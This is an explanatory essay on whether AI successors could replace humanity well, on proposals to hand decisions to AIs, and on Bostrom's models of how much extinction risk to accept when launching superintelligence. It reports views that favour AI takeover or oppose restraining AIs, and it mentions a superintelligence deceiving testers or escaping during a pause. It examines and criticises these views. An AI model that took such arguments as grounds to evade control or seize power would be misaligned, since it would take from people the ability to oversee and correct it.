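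*Should The Future Be Human?* is more doubtful that AIs would be conscious. Consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing resembling them. Octopuses are decent evidence that consciousness doesn't require a human brain, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't require a brain at all, because they have neurons too. Asking AIs whether they are conscious won't help much, since a system trained on human writing would probably talk about its feelings whether or not it had any.

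Someone who is unsure whether AI successors would be conscious can still estimate the value of a future without humans. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the successors are conscious, that a conscious civilisation would be 70% as valuable as a human one (Pressman's guess), and that an unconscious one would be worth nothing. The expected value of their future is then 28% of the value of a human one. It would be lower if the successors might be conscious and miserable.

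*Should The Future Be Human?* also lists clearly separate individuals among the things a good future should have. Many copies of one model, working together, might be closer to a hive mind than to a nation. Whether the copies count separately could greatly change the total value of such a future. If a billion copies have exactly the same pleasant hour, some people would count a billion pleasant hours and others would count one.

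A future without humans might also lack art or curiosity, which matters to anyone who thinks a good world needs more than pleasure. An AI with almost any goal would study physics, since even a paperclip maximiser could use it to build better paperclip machines. But if people make music largely to show off to each other, an AI without that motive might never make any.

### Christiano on which AIs would make good successors

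In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano distinguishes between an AI that deserves moral concern because it can suffer and one that is fit to take over the universe because it would do something worthwhile with it. People often confuse the two. Similarly, many people who deserve not to be tortured would make terrible presidents. Christiano worries that sympathy for AIs could lead people to hand them control for the wrong reason.

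He thinks many people would be happy with whatever AI descendants choose to do because they picture AIs as humanity's children. He finds it equally reasonable to compare AIs to corporations, which people also made. An automated PepsiCo could spread through space pursuing its own equivalent of profit.

Some unaligned AIs might still be good successors, and Christiano suggests an unusual way to look for one. Researchers would simulate evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then check whether its members were "nice". If they were, humans would hand over the real world to them. Being nice includes being willing to make the same offer to a civilisation they had simulated. Christiano's reasoning resembles the Golden Rule, because humans might also be living in a simulation, and if every civilisation gave control only to those that would do the same for others,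 each would have a reason to cooperate.

The proposal has obvious problems. A full simulation might need as much computing power as a whole civilisation, although Christiano hopes that tests that need less would be enough. The simulated people could suffer, perhaps billions of them. They might also suspect that they are being tested and fake their kindness.

Christiano concludes that aligned AI is the better goal even if somebody knows how to build a good successor. Humans with aligned AI could think for longer and still hand over the universe later, whereas a handover might be irreversible. He treats building a good successor as a possible fallback if alignment proves too hard.

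Plan B makes sense in principle. Suppose an attempt at alignment has a 50% chance of success and leaves nothing of value if it fails. If only the long run counts, a successor sure to achieve 70% of the value of a human future would be better. But developers would have to know that the successor was good. If they were only 50% sure, it would be worth 35% on average, and the attempt at alignment would be the better choice. Checking what an AI would do with the universe once nobody can stop it looks about as hard as checking whether it is aligned.

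### Barnett on unaligned AI

Barnett went further in 2024, arguing that someone who holds the total view has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI at all. Alignment makes AIs share human preferences, but a utilitarian wants beings to be happy or satisfied, whoever they are and whatever they want. Barnett doesn't think an AI's wish to make a paperclip is much sillier than a person's wish for a luxury watch, since neither object matters much but fulfilling either wish could satisfy someone.

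He also doubts that humans would make better use of the universe than unaligned AIs would. Few people are utilitarians, and a shrinking share of people want children. He expects people with aligned AI to spend their new wealth mainly on themselves and their families. The AIs producing these goods would then be conscious only if conscious AIs were cheaper to run, and the same would hold if unaligned AIs were in charge. People also like to leave nature alone, while AIs without that preference might turn wilderness into data centres full of happy minds. He concludes that work on alignment is plausibly about neutral on the total view. He still thinks the death of everyone would be terrible, mainly because of the harm to the people who would die.

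Critics answer that most of the value in the future would come from people who create it on purpose. Suppose a civilisation's resources yield one unit of value as a by-product of ordinary activity, but would yield 1,000 units if used deliberately to create good lives. A civilisation that devotes 1% of its resources to that purpose gets about 11 units, 10 of them from the 1%, compared with one unit if it devotes nothing. A few altruists in a rich human civilisation could therefore add more value than everyone else's spending.

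This is a good objection, because much of Barnett's argument is about ordinary consumption. He answers that AIs trained on human writing would pick up human moral ideas, and that some might act on them more consistently than humans do. Nobody knows what share of their resources AIs or humans would really devote to good lives, but if AIs devoted 2%, they would outscore the humans in the example by 21 to 11.

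A more pessimistic reply is that very few of the goals an AI could have would lead it to create anything valuable. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible needs factories, but it has no reason to fill them with contented workers. This is largely why Soares expects misaligned AI to leave the universe worthless. Barnett replies that an AI's goals aren't picked at random, because developers train AIs on vast amounts of human text. He therefore expects an AI's preferences to roughly resemble human ones even if alignment fails. He also thinks an AI with odd goals could enjoy reaching them. Training on human text does make a goal like paperclips less likely, but it may not ensure that AIs enjoy anything. If feelings turn out to use extra computing power, competing AIs will have a reason to remove them.

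Barnett's argument is stronger if satisfied preferences count by themselves, since then the AIs needn't feel anything. But if every satisfied preference adds value, a chip whose memory holds the number seven adds value if the chip wants that. A warehouse of such chips could then be worth more than human civilisation, while a galaxy run by one AI with a single wish might contain only one satisfied preference. Most people would probably say that a preference matters only if its owner can care about the result, which makes consciousness important again.

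### The worthy successor movement

Shiller, Christiano and Barnett were writing mainly for readers interested in such arguments. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, wants developers to adopt succession as their goal. By a "worthy successor" he means a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. The two traits he most looks for are consciousness and the ability to keep producing new forms of life and value. In his interview series on the subject, which ended with The Trajectory's interview *Joscha Bach*, he asks which minds deserve to steer the future after humanity.

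The journalist Sigal Samuel brought the movement to a wider audience in May 2026 with Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. She calls its members AI successionists, people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to restrain AIs or even to align them with human values. At one of their events, an invite-only symposium on worthy successors, the former congressman Brad Carson disagreed, insisting that AI should be a tool for human flourishing.

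A few eminent people hold similar views. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When a reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks few people believe this, but that those who do hold very influential positions.

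Sutton's comparison of AI to children supports his view less than he thinks. Parents let children go their own way because they expect them to turn out roughly human, and because grown children rarely kill their parents. If a child were likely to murder the whole family, most parents would want a way to stop them.

Faggella's programme is more careful, because he asks what a successor must be like instead of welcoming any AI that wins. But nobody knows how to test for either of the two traits he requires, and a company that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on an AI would have a strong interest in declaring it worthy.

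*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the appeal of these ideas psychologically. Building or watching a technology that might kill everyone is painful, and believing that humanity's replacement is heroic or inevitable eases the pain. This may well be part of why the ideas spread, but the explanation doesn't show that they are false. A successionist could just as easily say that people cling to human survival out of fear of death.

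### Taking humanity's side

Many people would reject replacing humans with AIs even if they were certain the AIs would be happier. They want the future to belong to humans simply because they are human. Barnett calls this preference speciesism, since it favours beings only for belonging to a group, and he thinks that is a decent reason to reject the preference.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favoring humans in *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. People judge from a human point of view, and "she's a human being" is a perfectly good reason to help someone. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who take over the Earth, study humanity fairly and decide that the world would be better without it. Even if they could prove this by their own standards, Williams thought the sensible response would be to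 ask people which side they were on.

Similarly, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery argues that people can legitimately prefer a human future without first proving that humans are better than machines by some neutral measure. Anyone who names such a measure, whether intelligence or capacity for joy, has to accept that a machine could one day score higher.

Critics of Williams usually object that racists also take their own side. His defenders can answer that partiality has limits. A mother may rescue her own child before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child to save her own. Partiality of this kind would let humans refuse to make way for AIs, but not torture AIs that can suffer.

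How strongly partiality toward humans counts against replacing us depends on the form it takes. Someone could give human lives extra weight, so that each counts for, say, 1,000 machine lives. That weight easily favors humans if they would otherwise fill the universe with about as many good lives as the AIs would. But if only the eight billion people now alive were at stake, the 700 trillion machine lives in the successor scenario would still outweigh them unless the weight exceeded 87,500. Someone who thinks that no number of happy machines could justify replacing us therefore can't rely on extra weight, and needs to say that people have a right to refuse, whatever the totals.

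Partiality towards humans also depends on what someone values about them. People a million years from now may differ from us as much as some AIs would. People who value human DNA, human culture or only their own grandchildren would disagree about which future beings to favour.

### Who counts as human

Some philosophers define humanity very broadly. Nick Bostrom defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones.

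Suppose conscious AIs kill all humans and build a great civilisation. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but humanity would survive on Bostrom's definition. Greaves and MacAskill could say the same if the AIs count as descendants. If the AIs were intelligent but felt nothing, humanity would still survive on Bostrom's definition, but probably not on Greaves and MacAskill's, since beings without feelings may have no moral status.

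Torres points out that two people can both say "we must prevent human extinction" and want opposite things. One wants to keep *Homo sapiens* alive, while the other might be working to replace it with something better and not consider that extinction. The same ambiguity could affect a law or company charter that promised to protect "humanity" without defining it.

For the same reason, Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to Samuel's label. Many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but hope that aligned AI will help them merge with machines or upload their minds. They want the successors to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres thinks that our species would disappear either way, and that a label that covers only one group makes the other look harmless.

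The case of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, shows how much depends on interpretation. He wrote in 2017 that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that even his good outcome involves the end of our species. But Altman's examples of merging range from uploading brains to becoming close friends with a chatbot, and chatbot friendships leave *Homo sapiens* intact. In October 2026 Elon Musk caused a similar argument. He called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a biological bootloader, and many readers took him to be endorsing replacement, as Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

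Torres is right that the species would end if everyone chose to upload, but this would not wrong people in the way a massacre would. Someone can want the freedom to upload without wanting the disappearance of people who refuse.

### Killing everyone to make room

If only the sum of wellbeing matters, replacing people by force can be the right thing to do. Philosophers came to this problem through an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. In 1958 R. N. Smart pointed out that, on this view, a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. This became known as the world destruction argument.

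The philosopher Simon Knutsson, in a paper named after the argument, replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem. It also implies that someone should kill everyone if they could then replace the victims with happier beings. Suppose the Earth can support eight billion beings for a million years, and the replacements would be just 1% happier than humans. If an average human has one unit of wellbeing a year, the replacements would add 80 trillion units over that time. Even if each killing caused suffering worth 100 units, the total suffering would be 800 billion units, a hundredth of the gain.

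A utilitarian can answer that no real person could be sure the plan would work. The replacements might be unconscious, or the attempt might fail and leave survivors in a ruined world. That is a sound reason not to try, but a negative utilitarian can say much the same about Smart's weapon, and neither has explained why success would be wrong.

A strict utilitarian also gets little help from the fact that AIs could leave the Earth alone by giving up only a tiny fraction of their resources. That fraction is still large in absolute terms, because the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 200,000 machine minds for each person now alive, if each mind used 100 watts. Someone who only adds up wellbeing would still want the sunlight used for those minds.

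Other theories do better to varying degrees:

| Theory | Does it favour replacing everyone with happier beings? | What it costs to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, combined with consequentialism | Yes | – |
| Average view: maximise average wellbeing | Yes, if the newcomers are happier on average | – |
| Prioritarianism: gains to the worse off count for more | Yes, if there are enough newcomers | – |
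| Negative utilitarianism | No, because happiness counts for nothing | It favours painless destruction with no replacements at all |
| Simple person-affecting view | No, because the newcomers don't count | It also ignores the misery of future beings |
| Strict ban on killing | It forbids the act | The replacement world may still rank as better |

The simple person-affecting view most clearly avoids approving of a future without humans, but it still permits some killing. A consequentialist who counts only people alive now would approve of killing a million of them if their deaths helped the other eight billion enough.

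If the world that replaces ours is better, a bystander who accepts a strict ban on killing might still have a reason to be pleased when an AI kills people to bring it about. Many people find this nearly as hard to accept as the killing itself. Those who accept the ban may also have to say whether it still holds when killing one innocent person is the only way to save everyone else.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that people have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something slightly better. On this view, a museum shouldn't burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. If this applies to people and to humanity as a whole, replacement would have to offer far more than a 1% improvement. Cohen's view doesn't specify how much more, and the gains on the total view are so large that a modest preference for what exists might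 not outweigh them.

### A good world with a terrible origin

A future without humans could be good even if the killing that led to it was among the worst crimes imaginable. Some prosperous countries stand on land whose earlier inhabitants died through conquest. The people who live there now may have good lives, and it may be good that they exist, but that doesn't justify the conquest.

Sparing humanity would take so few resources that AIs that kill everyone anyway probably also care little about other weaker beings, which may include most of the minds in their civilisation. Suppose that half of the AIs capable of taking over are kind and half are indifferent, and that kind AIs kill everyone 10% of the time while indifferent ones do so 70% of the time. If the AIs do kill everyone, the chance that they are kind falls from one in two to one in eight. These numbers are invented, but it is hard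 to dispute that killing everyone is evidence against kindness. A world where AIs succeed humanity by killing it is therefore likely to be worse than one where they succeed it peacefully.

This makes Barnett's argument less reassuring about a violent takeover. He could still be right that indifferent AIs would enjoy their own lives, but they would have less reason to make sure that the minds they put to work did too.

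### Handing over decisions and dividing space

People could also hand power to AIs without anybody dying. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that they should in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The essay's central claim is that the best future for humanity is one in which humans no longer make most high-stakes decisions. It is a personal guest post by a pseudonymous blogger, who wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

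The blogger thinks AIs could make better decisions than people because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Developers can try to build goodness into an AI, whereas evolution never selected humans for goodness as such. Superintelligence will also create problems that are too hard and arrive too quickly for people to handle, such as how to divide the resources of space before rivals waste them in a race. The AIs should be willing to reason about ethics and change their minds, because today's moral views probably contain large errors that people would not want to make permanent.

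Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for a handover. People should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. The AIs should have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and they should be good at philosophy, perhaps as judged by professional philosophers. They should also have a record of smaller successes, such as running a company well.

The argument relies heavily on a guess about how good the future would be without a handover to AI, and few people would bet humanity's independence on such a guess. The blogger compares a world optimised for the correct values, a world run on a compromise between reasonable values, and an unguided world like today's. He or she guesses that the compromise has less than 10% of the value of the optimal world, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. An unguided human future would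 then be worth less than 1% of the best. If only the long run counted, even a handover with a 2% chance of perfect success and a 98% chance of leaving nothing would look better. But if a human future were worth half of the best, the handover would need more than a 50% chance of success.

The test of philosophical ability also may not distinguish an AI that has discovered a surprising moral truth from one whose training has gone wrong. Both might recommend, for example, that happier machines replace humans. Professional philosophers couldn't easily tell the two AIs apart, because philosophers disagree about whether that recommendation is right.

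The proposal to divide space partly addresses this worry. Current human values would govern the region around the Earth, while AIs would use distant space to produce as much value as possible. If humans kept the whole Milky Way, they would have a dozen stars for every person now alive, and people who care mainly about their own families and traditions could preserve them. The galaxy could be about a billionth of what is within reach, so people who want to maximise value would lose almost nothing.

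The deal is attractive and suits most people, who want things close to home, but it leaves serious difficulties. Human concerns extend beyond the galaxy, and someone who objects to the torture of digital minds will object to it anywhere. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as value in distant space. On the total view, the best outcome might be enormous numbers of barely good lives. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. If the threshold is 5 and each life scores 1, each one makes the world worse by 4. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if there are no moral facts to discover, AIs could act as if a parliament of moral theories were voting, with seats in proportion to what people would believe after careful reflection.

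Enforcement may be the largest difficulty. AIs with a billion times as many resources as humans could break the agreement, so humans would depend entirely on the AIs' character. The division therefore offers no protection against a misaligned AI and could only settle a disagreement about what aligned AIs should do.

Bentham's Bulldog denies that a handover would take away people's rights. If digital minds can fare well or badly, a society that denied them votes would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. Giving them votes would follow liberal tradition, and they could be so numerous that they would gradually come to make nearly all decisions. Someone who fears that outcome is unlikely to be reassured, but the point about applying liberal principles consistently is fair.

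By late 2026 people in the AI industry were arguing over handover. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that someone building AI at a large laboratory didn't prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, disavows handover, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. *Being Against Handoverism* replies that such plans are unstable, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligent AI. In late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also denied that he or the company supported handover. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's earlier writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise.

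Connor Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and he calls the idea extremely unpopular with the general public. The estimate is one observer's impression. Public dislike of handover would not show what people think of AI successors, because someone could refuse to be ruled by machines and still be glad that they would survive if humanity died out for some other reason. A useful survey would have separate questions about handover and AI successors, and would specify whether the machines could feel anything.

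## How much risk of universal death is worth taking for people now alive

If medicine stays roughly as it is, nearly everyone now alive will die within a century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk of immediate death people should accept for a chance to escape this. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but Bostrom replies that one could equally say this will happen if nobody does.

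Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. The surgery might kill him this afternoon, but without it he will probably die within months. The patient would want to know how dangerous the operation is, how long he could live if it worked, and whether a better surgeon might be free next month. Bostrom prefers this to the comparison some writers make with Russian roulette, which suggests that people who decline to play are safe.

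Bostrom takes a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive. He also leaves out what he calls arcane matters, such as digital minds, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He doesn't claim that the considerations he includes are the only ones that matter ethically.

### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence is launched successfully, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls permanently to about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

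Let x be the chance of failure. Launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as x is below about 97%. At 97%, people would trade a fairly reliable 40 years for a 3% chance of 1,400, which averages 42.

The general version uses the yearly death rate m and the quality of life q, with 0 for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch. Someone with a constant death rate m lives 1/m years on average, and those years are worth q/m. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which gives

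x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If superintelligence were much less useful and raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33% (1 − 40/60). If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would rise to 67%.

These thresholds assume that everyone gets the treatments. If only a tenth of people got them, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. If only 3,000 billionaires got them, the average would rise by about four and a half hours, and hardly any risk would be worth taking.

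Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence might be higher than 97%, perhaps as high as 100%, because misaligned AI might not kill everyone. This follows only if the survivors benefit. On Greenblatt's estimate, a takeover kills half of humanity on average. If the survivors then lived another 1,400 years, even a certain takeover would raise average remaining life expectancy to 700 years, but if they lived only the ordinary 40 more years, it would cut the average to 20.

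### When waiting is worth it

Developers can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's second model, research reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years.

Suppose the current chance of catastrophe is P and developers consider waiting one more year. The research will lower P a little, so everyone still alive will have a better chance of a very long life. But 2.5% of people will die during the year. Each of them loses the chance of a long life that an immediate launch would have offered, which was 1 − P. Waiting is therefore worth it, roughly, if

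the year's fall in P > m₀ × (1 − P).

The exact condition subtracts m₁, which is only 0.07 percentage points, from the right-hand side, because people who wait also live through the year. If research reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when P has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

For example, suppose the risk is 50% today and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the first year the risk falls by 5 percentage points, while deaths during the wait offset only 1.25 points of that gain (2.5% × 50%), so developers should wait. Later, the yearly reduction shrinks, and the people who die waiting miss a launch that would have been more likely to succeed. With r = −ln(0.9) = 0.105, the yearly gain and loss are equal at a risk of 18.6%. The risk reaches that level after ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 = 9.4 years, the same delay that Bostrom gives in his table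 of results. About 21% of the people alive today would have died by then, but average life expectancy would still be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

The following table shows the best delay for several other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
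| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

The 14.3 years in the top right-hand corner of Bostrom's table is a misprint. A reader who rebuilt the model found that the formula gives 31.4.

The first row has the disturbing implication that if safety research is going badly, people should launch sooner, even at a 69% risk of killing everyone, because waiting reduces the risk so little. But the model also shows that faster research would be very valuable. With a starting risk of 50%, life expectancy is 700 years if research removes 1% of the risk each year, 910 if it removes 10%, and about 1,230 if it removes half. Anyone who accepts the model should therefore want to spend a great deal on speeding up safety research before considering a launch at such odds.

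### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

The calculations so far give a year of life in the 33rd century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about benefits far in the future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter of a year today. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97% to 44%.

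Life after a successful launch might also be better, which would make people more willing to take risks. The prospect of a better life can reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want that life to start soon. Bostrom calculates the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year. If life gets no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the delay from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7.

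Even a very good future justifies only a limited risk, because a better future also makes it more important to improve the chance of reaching it. With a discount rate of 3% and the same rate of safety progress, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by raising the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life to the power of 0.74, a figure in line with studies of how people value longer lives. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is worth 0.84 times as much as the life one already has (0.5 × 1.67) and should be declined.

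The next table adds these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best delay if a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Also life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Also diminishing returns | 61% | 8.4 years |

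The best delay changes much less than the threshold. Bostrom's most famous number, 97%, is therefore a poor guide to the best choice in his fuller models when people can wait. In the last row, people would launch when the risk had fallen to about 21%, which is still higher than the one-in-six risk in Russian roulette.

### The old, the young and the worst off

Older people have more reason to hurry than younger people. In the simple model without discounting, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a person who expects to live another 10 years should want developers to wait about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want them to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or miserable also have more reason to hurry than those who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

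Bostrom argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to gains for the worse off, should favour an earlier launch. The old and sick are badly off partly because they have little time left, and they can't wait for a safer launch.

This depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think a life is complete after about 70 years, so dying at 30 is a tragedy but living to 700 instead of 70 adds little. On this view, the young are worse off because they haven't yet had their 70 years, and launching superintelligence could take those years from them, so the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom thinks this view is appealing because old age today often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health. This is good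 evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that anyone would value a thousandth year.

Love for other people probably changes the result less. Grandparents may want developers to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want developers to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### A short pause at the end

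Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply just after developers build AGI and before they deploy it widely, because researchers will then be able to test AGI directly and use it to help with their work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. He expects progress to slow again as researchers run out of easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, developers have just built AGI and the risk is 50%. For about four months, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year. For the next year the rate is 25%, then 5% for five years, and then 2%. After the first 16 months the risk is about 26%. Waiting another five years would only lower it to about 20%, and roughly one in eight people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The best pause is therefore 16 months. If the starting risk were 80%, the best pause would be a little over six years.

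The same reasoning can favour speeding up the stage before AGI, then pausing before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is ten years away, safety research reduces the risk by only 5% a year until then, and the risk today is 50%. If developers could have AGI immediately, the best plan would be to get it now, pause for 16 months and then launch.

He also considers a version in which developers don't know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%.

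The advice to hurry towards AGI depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, whose rates Bostrom assumed rather than measured. It also requires developers to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom notes that leading developers are only months ahead of their rivals, so none of them could pause alone for long. His model also puts all the danger at the launch, but a superintelligence might deceive its testers or escape from them during the pause. That would make the pause itself dangerous, and reaching it ten years earlier would be less attractive.

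Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he doesn't conclude that governments should or shouldn't impose a pause. A badly executed pause might drive AI development underground, shift it to the military or turn into a permanent ban.

### Leaving out future people

Many readers objected to the whole approach. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, compared the paper's person-affecting view to advice for someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others die for it. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

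Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a parliament of moral theories, so it is worth knowing what it implies. He also said that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. He thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived out their lives happily.

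Habryka is right about the politicians, and public surveys by Coleman and colleagues also suggest that most people think extinction would be bad. Bostrom is still entitled to examine one value theory at a time, but his paper doesn't always limit its claims to the theory it is examining. He calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if nobody matters except people now alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which a failed operation does not.

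One reader tested how much the result depends on leaving out future people by assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the future safer for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely selfish people would launch after eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%, and would expect to live 1,120 years. If they accepted 1,008 years instead, they could wait 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%. Under this assumption, every delay in Bostrom's first timing table grew to at least four years. A fairly small sacrifice could therefore remove most of the danger, although about a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch.

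### The 97% bargain

Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. The reader imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as in the gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the deal monstrous. Anyone with a further-loss view should think the gamble is even worse, because the deal would leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

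Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. It leaves out much that matters, including diminishing returns and how benefits are distributed. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the two have the same results on average. The lottery would also leave some people with far more life than others, which egalitarians would count against it.

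His account of what the model shows is correct, but his paper lists these thresholds under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", so the misreading was easy to make. His later models also permit the same trade at lower risks. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in his first timing model is when the risk is still 32%. By that model's measure, launching then is as good as killing a random third of humanity so that everyone else could live for centuries.

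The distinction between killing people and allowing progress supports Bostrom's argument less than he suggests. A government that failed to ban superintelligence might claim that it was only allowing progress, but the developers who launched it would be doing something they knew could kill everyone.

### What people want besides more years

People want many things that a count of healthy years leaves out. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that they may want to live in a world they understand. People now alive have these wishes, so even a person-affecting view could count them.

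Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes. He thought concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for parents favours an earlier one. He wanted a separate study of extinction risk to address the wish that the world should not end. On the wish to understand the world, he noted that most people already can't explain the devices they use, and that AI might explain things better.

If most people now alive strongly want humanity to continue, a launch that kills everyone frustrates that wish as well as ending their lives. The second reply leaves this wish for later, which makes an early launch look better for these people than it is.

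Others in the discussion doubted that the wish is very strong. One argued that people have fewer and fewer children, save little for the distant future and mostly debate politics that affects the living. This shows that people usually put themselves and their families first, but not how they would choose if everyone's survival were at stake, because having fewer children doesn't endanger anyone else.

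People might also place little value on living for centuries. If they place no value on the extra years, the model's threshold falls to zero unless life also gets better. If life becomes twice as good, the threshold is 50%. So people who don't want to live to 1,000 could still have a reason to take a large risk, but only if superintelligence made their lives better.

The model also leaves out futures worse than death, because Bostrom assumes that q, the quality of life, is positive both before and after a successful launch. Any chance that q would be negative after the launch would lower the risk worth taking.

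### Long life without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is weaker if people could live much longer without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary medical progress doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in the simple model would rise from 9.4 years to 15.3, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 10%.

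In a more dramatic example, Bostrom supposes that people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years to launch advanced AI, because most of them would still be alive. No more of them would die during those 50 years than would die in ten years today.

He models safety research in great detail but, as one critic complained, never estimates how likely such progress is. This is a serious gap, because he admits that a breakthrough could change the best date by decades. Most of his tables assume that the death rate stays constant until launch.

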